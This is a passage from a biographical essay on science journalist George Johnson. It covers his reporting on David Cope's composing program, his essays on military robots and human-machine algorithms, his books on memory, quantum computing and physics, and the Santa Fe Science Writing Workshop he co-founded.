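Johnson's second AI cover story of 1997, "Undiscovered Bach? No, a Computer Wrote It", ran on November 11. David Cope, a music professor at the University of California at Santa Cruz, had written the program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). The story was about whether a machine could write music that listeners would take for a great composer's.

Cope entered large portions of a composer's music into the program, which used them to create new pieces in the same style. In the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he says he started only because he wanted to understand what style was. Then friends and colleagues told him the results might fool someone if human musicians played them. He also needed to publish something if he was going to spend so much time programming and still get promoted.

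By 1987 the program was good enough to help Cope finish an opera he had struggled with for seven years. Slate's *A computer program is writing great, original works of classical music* (2010) describes how he listened to its output, kept what he liked and finished in two weeks. He told nobody at the time, and the opera got the best reviews of his career.

Those reviews were of Cope and the program together, because he had thrown out whatever he disliked, as Lenat did when he went through Eurisko's results every morning. Cope gradually did less of the composing, and in 1992 the program produced 1,500 symphonies and 1,000 piano sonatas. Those pieces are a better test of what it could do alone, but only if somebody listened to a fair sample.

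Douglas Hofstadter is a more useful witness than most because he had praised "Machinery of the Mind" for showing how easily slick demonstrations can mislead, and he had revered Chopin all his life. In the spring of 1995 he found a Chopin-style mazurka in one of Cope's books and was certain it would not fool him. He played it several times "with mounting confusion and surprise", he recalls in Outlook India's *Sounds Like Bach*. Years later he still had not decided what to make of it.

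Johnson had suggested in his 1986 prologue that a novelist's style might be reduced to statistics about adjectives. Cope had tried something similar with composers, and the results were good enough to unsettle an expert. Programs can now generate whole songs, including the singing, from a typed description.

### Robot soldiers and human algorithms

In the 2000s, Johnson wrote regularly about computing, including supercomputers at Los Alamos, programs that filter spam and the death of Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In two essays for the Week in Review, he discussed questions about AI that are still current.

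The first, in February 2005, was about military robots and had the headline "Who Do You Trust More: G.I. Joe or A.I. Joe?" Johnson had come across the subject in 1984, when the Pentagon was planning self-guided tanks and Richard Granger called the project dangerous. Granger objected to the project as a whole. The question in the headline is narrower, and an army could decide to trust robots more than soldiers without answering Granger's objection.

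The second essay, from September 2007, was headlined "An Oracle for Our Time, Part Man, Part Machine" and was about algorithms that combine the work of people and machines. The phrase suits today's chatbots rather well, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and their developers then adjust them using human ratings.

### After the column

Johnson has written much less for the Times since "Raw Data" ended. He reviewed two books, in 2017 and 2018, and then wrote obituaries of the physicists Leon Lederman, Murray Gell-Mann and Freeman Dyson. His next article, an obituary of the Nobel laureate Chen Ning Yang, who died at 103, appeared more than five years later, on October 18, 2025. It seems to be his latest, though he may have written it well before then, since newspapers often prepare obituaries of famous people years in advance.

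Johnson's résumé lists his contract with the Times as continuing, but its latest awards and lectures date from 2014, so the entry may be out of date. He has also been a "New York Times Expert" on educational trips to Chernobyl, the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva and a solar eclipse in South America, according to SFI Press' *George Johnson*.

Johnson seems not to have commented publicly on chatbots, other present-day AI, or the risks of AI. His April 2016 column is apparently his last article on AI, published more than six years before ChatGPT came out.

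## The later books and the Santa Fe Science Writing Workshop

Johnson published seven more books after *Machinery of the Mind*, none of them about AI. The two closest to the subject are *In the Palaces of Memory* (1991), about how brains store experience, and *A Shortcut Through Time* (2003), about quantum computers. The other five deal with physics, astronomy, famous experiments and cancer. From 1996 Johnson also helped run a workshop for people who wanted to write about science.

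### Three people studying memory

Johnson wrote the first of these books while he was an editor at the Week in Review. In his preface, Johnson (1991), in *In the Palaces of Memory*, recalls that for three years he could hardly stay interested in anything else. What fascinated him was that every conversation physically changes the brain. It even made him uneasy about free speech, on which he had been an absolutist. If an insult leaves a physical mark, he thought, it is harder to explain why the law should treat it differently from a thrown rock. (A compliment leaves a physical mark too, so the mark alone can't be what makes the rock illegal.)

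*Memories Are Made of This* (1991), a Los Angeles Times review, summarizes the basic biology of memory. A neuron receives signals from thousands of other neurons, some of which excite it and some of which inhibit it. If the excitatory signals outweigh the inhibitory ones, the neuron fires and passes a signal on through junctions called synapses. Seeing a new face activates a particular set of neurons, which form a circuit. When you see the face again, the same circuit fires and you recognize it.

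Johnson told the story through three researchers. Gary Lynch, a neurobiologist at the University of California at Irvine, wanted to know what holds such a circuit together. He kept tissue from rats' brains in dishes, measured its tiny voltages, then cut it into very thin slices and searched them under an electron microscope for the trace of an event. His answer was chemical: "This enzyme eating that protein causes memory." The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *In the Palaces of Memory* called this hypothesis controversial.

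Leon Cooper, a physicist at Brown University, had shared a Nobel Prize for explaining superconductivity. He used computer simulations to study how large numbers of neurons might together produce a mind. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California at San Diego, had studied neurobiology and believed that mental states simply are brain states. She was resigned to the possibility that neuroscience would one day absorb philosophy.

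These fields had mostly ignored one another. Johnson's *Introduction* (1991) describes the study of the mind as a teetering tower, with philosophers at the top, psychologists and computer scientists on the middle floors, and neurobiologists far below, like maintenance workers. When Lynch spoke at a meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in the 1980s, he half expected the different tribes to exchange beads and trinkets.

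Neural networks gave them something in common. Psychologists and computer scientists were programming computers to imitate thousands of neurons working together, while Lynch was looking for the chemistry that adjusts the connections in a living brain. Five years earlier, Johnson had written mainly about expert systems, so the new book took him much closer to the approach that later produced AlphaGo. But Cooper was trying to explain brains, and the book does not forecast AI's future.

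Most of the reviews that Johnson quotes on his web page for *In the Palaces of Memory* are enthusiastic. Kirkus Reviews was cooler, as it had been about his first book. Its reviewer thought the portraits, including one of the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, livened up a "sometimes tedious discourse". (Kirkus dates the book to February 1990, evidently a year too early.)

### Writing before the winner is known

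Johnson explains in the preface that he was writing about "science in the making, not science already done", as he had in "Machinery of the Mind". Once scientists accept a theory, people forget the competing ones and tidy up the story. He complains that most newspaper accounts make science look like butterfly collecting, with each fact chloroformed and pinned to a board. Reporters rarely describe how anyone builds a theory. If they mention it at all, they assume the high school version, in which a scientist tests a hypothesis and drops it if the experiment fails.

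Johnson thought scientists hardly ever abandon an attractive idea when evidence conflicts with it. They are about as willing to do so as a novelist is to abandon a half-written novel, so they modify or reinforce parts of the theory instead. At worst, Johnson writes, a troubled theory can collect so many elaborations that it resembles the conspiracy theories in *Architects of Fear*.

The comparison raises an awkward question about what separates a stubborn scientist from a follower of Lyndon LaRouche. Johnson answers that competition and tests against reality weed out bad theories. On this view, individual scientists can be quite unreasonable as long as their rivals are free to attack them. But while a field is unfinished, neither the reporter nor the reader can tell which theories will survive, and a reader who has spent many pages in Lynch's laboratory will probably want Lynch to be right.

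That is a drawback of Johnson's method, but a writer who waits until the contest is over has to reconstruct the doubts from the memories of people who now know the answer. Stuart Sutherland, reviewing the book in Nature, thought it threw perhaps as much light on how science is done as any book since *The Double Helix*, the memoir James Watson wrote after winning the race to discover DNA's structure.

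### Quantum computing without the mathematics

*A Shortcut Through Time* began when Kevin Kelly, one of the founders of Wired magazine, told Johnson that the world needed a short book on how a quantum computer would work. In the *Preface* (Johnson, 2003), Johnson promises "metaphor instead of mathematics" and says he has left out the scientists' personalities, which he had relied on for much of his book on memory.

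In *A Shortcut Through Time*, Johnson starts from the idea that a computer is "just a box with a bunch of switches". It hardly matters what the switches are made of. The Publishers Weekly reviewer mentions his example of a 1970s tic-tac-toe machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. The switches could even be single atoms. But atoms obey quantum mechanics, so an atomic switch can be in a superposition, a combination of on and off. Physicists call such a switch a qubit.

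Three ordinary switches have eight possible patterns, from off-off-off to on-on-on, and can hold only one at a time, while three qubits can hold all eight at once. Every extra qubit doubles the number, so ten can hold 1,024. It sounds as though a quantum computer could work on every possible answer to a problem at the same time.

But reading a quantum computer's output gives you only one answer, picked at random. If it has worked out eight answers, getting one of them by chance is no better than guessing. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the answer you get likely to be informative. Peter Shor's algorithm does this for factoring large numbers, which would make it possible to break codes that depend on the difficulty of factoring. The physicist Dirk Bouwmeester noted in *The crazy world of quantum computing* (Physics World, 2003) that Johnson takes quite a few chapters to reveal this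 limitation.

Greg Kuperberg, a mathematician at the University of California at Davis, made the most serious criticism, in SIAM News' *Mathematics, Metaphor, and the State of Quantum Computation* (2003). He thought the description of qubits as holding every pattern at once had some truth to it but was very misleading. He preferred to compare a qubit to a random bit, which is 0 with some probability and 1 otherwise. A qubit has two numbers called amplitudes, *a* for 0 and *b* for 1, and their squared sizes are the probabilities:

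|*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1

If the amplitudes are 3/5 and 4/5, for example, the probability of reading 0 is 9/25, or 36 percent, and the probability of reading 1 is 64 percent. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (or complex), so they can cancel each other out. Quantum algorithms use this to make wrong answers less likely.

The two pictures give different times for finding one item among *N* possibilities. A computer that could try everything in parallel would take only as long as a single guess. The best general quantum method, Lov Grover's algorithm, needs roughly √*N* steps, or about a thousand for a million possibilities, which is still much faster than trying them one by one.

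Some of the book's admirers seem to have come away with the picture Kuperberg warned about. Cristina Escoda, a doctoral student in string theory at Cambridge, praised the book's lucid reasoning in her review, *A shortcut through time* (Escoda, 2004). But she presented the three-switch example as the central difference between ordinary and quantum computers and did not mention the catch. The Kirkus reviewer used the ten-switch version in much the same way. Short reviews have to leave things out, and Johnson does explain the catch in the book.

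Johnson defended his imprecise metaphors by saying he wanted readers to see him try one and then discard it for a better one. He called the result "a series of increasingly better cartoons". Kuperberg found an example in Johnson's account of Shor's algorithm. Johnson writes on page 72 that the algorithm produces the factors themselves, then correctly explains on page 78 that it produces other numbers that lead to them. But according to Kuperberg, Johnson never replaces his imprecise description of the qubit with a better one.

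Kuperberg overstated his case when he concluded that nobody can understand quantum computing without mathematics, since his own comparison with a random bit explains a good deal of it in plain words. By his account, Johnson already explained exponential growth and modular arithmetic well, so Johnson could have used the comparison too without scaring readers off.

Bouwmeester also found some explanations too brief but called the book "a remarkable achievement". Johnson's web page for *A Shortcut Through Time* has even warmer praise, including Kelly's promise in Wired that "four hours later, you get it", though Kelly was not a neutral judge because he had asked for the book.

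### Books from Santa Fe

In *Fire in the Mind* (1995), Johnson returns to a question he had raised in the preface to his book on memory, whether scientists discover theories or invent them. The new book's preface, *Kivas, Moradas, and the Secrets of the Nuclear Age*, sets the question in northern New Mexico, where the physicists of Los Alamos live near Tewa Indians, the Penitentes, a Catholic brotherhood with secret rites, and the Santa Fe Institute, a research center that looks for laws of complexity. Johnson compares the history of science to climbing a tree. Each experiment is a fork, and after enough forks we can no longer see whether another branch would have led to an equally good theory. He calls himself agnostic between discovery and construction. Lewin (1995), reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Times in *Answers About the Universe*, called it brilliant and admired its parallels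 between scientific and mythological explanations. The parallels are more convincing as a description of why people want explanations than as a reason to doubt physics, because physics also has to make predictions that come true. Johnson had seen this difficulty in 1991, when he asked why our televisions work if electrons are only convenient fictions.

*Strange Beauty* (1999) is a biography of Murray Gell-Mann, who co-discovered and named quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Gell-Mann grew up poor in New York, attended Yale in his teens and won a Nobel Prize. He was torn over whether quarks were real particles or just useful mathematics, an example of the question Johnson had raised in *Fire in the Mind*. Johnson also wrote about Gell-Mann's insecurity, his perfectionism and his difficult friendship with Richard Feynman, his more famous colleague at Caltech. On his web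 page for the book (Johnson, 2023), Johnson quotes David Goodstein of Caltech, who did not envy Gell-Mann the experience of reading "so penetrating and perceptive a biography of himself". Gell-Mann later became influential at the Santa Fe Institute, whose press published a second edition in 2023, four years after his death, with a foreword by Douglas Hofstadter.

After *A Shortcut Through Time*, Johnson wrote two books about completed science. *Miss Leavitt's Stars* (2005) is about Henrietta Leavitt, the astronomer whose work on pulsating stars gave others a way to measure the distance to galaxies. *The Ten Most Beautiful Experiments* (2008) covers classic experiments. He returned to unfinished science with *The Cancer Chronicles* (2013), which he began after his then wife had cancer. She survived, according to The Open Notebook. The book led to the newspaper essays that won his second AAAS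 award.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, has shortlisted three of Johnson's books for its science book prize. *Royal Society Prizes for Science Books* (2010) lists *Fire in the Mind* for 1997 and *Strange Beauty* for 2001, and The Bookseller's *Royal Society Winton Prize shortlist revealed* adds *The Cancer Chronicles* for 2014. None of them won. The two books he wrote after 1986 that are closest to AI were not shortlisted.

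### The Santa Fe Science Writing Workshop

Johnson founded the workshop with Sandra Blakeslee, another science writer for the Times. Blakeslee dates its start to 1995, perhaps counting from when they began to plan it, but the first session opened on June 15, 1996. In a letter to the students that May, the workshop called it "a first-time effort; please excuse the rough edges" (Santa Fe Science Writing Workshop, 1996).

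On the first full day, the students went to the Santa Fe Institute to hear three scientists. One of them, Chris Fields, gave a talk called "Mythology of the Genome Project", according to the *1996 Santa Fe Science-Writing Workshop* schedule.

By 2004 the workshop was accepting about 40 people, who attended lectures together and then split into groups of about eight, each with one of five instructors. Students could bring an article, a book proposal or a short chapter for the group to criticize. Those with nothing to bring went to a press conference at the institute, then worked out an opening for an article and a plan for researching the rest. The workshop told them they could manage with pencils and a notebook.

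The students included working science writers, writers from other fields, press officers, and scientists who wondered whether they would prefer writing to research. The instructors included Natalie Angier, Deborah Blum, Dennis Overbye and several editors who had run science coverage at the Times and could tell students what editors wanted.

A developmental psychologist described the twelfth workshop in the Association for Psychological Science's *Postcard from a Summer Science Writing Workshop*. John Horgan, who also hosted an online discussion program with Johnson, told the students he did not believe in objective science journalism. At a mock press conference, the psychologist saw how easily a "brazen visionary scientist" could captivate a reporter who did not know the field. A chemist in the audience had to point out that the scientist's conclusions lacked factual support. Johnson's article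 on Eurisko illustrates the same problem.

The workshop no longer runs. After the 2022 session, Johnson and Blakeslee told former students that they had decided "to call it a wrap" after 25 workshops, about 1,000 students and more than 60 instructors. They had planned the 25th for May 2020, but their list of past sessions skips from 2019 to 2022, presumably because of the pandemic. They were talking to colleagues who might take over, though not in time for 2023, and nobody appears to have done so. Johnson's résumé still lists the workshop as running "to present".
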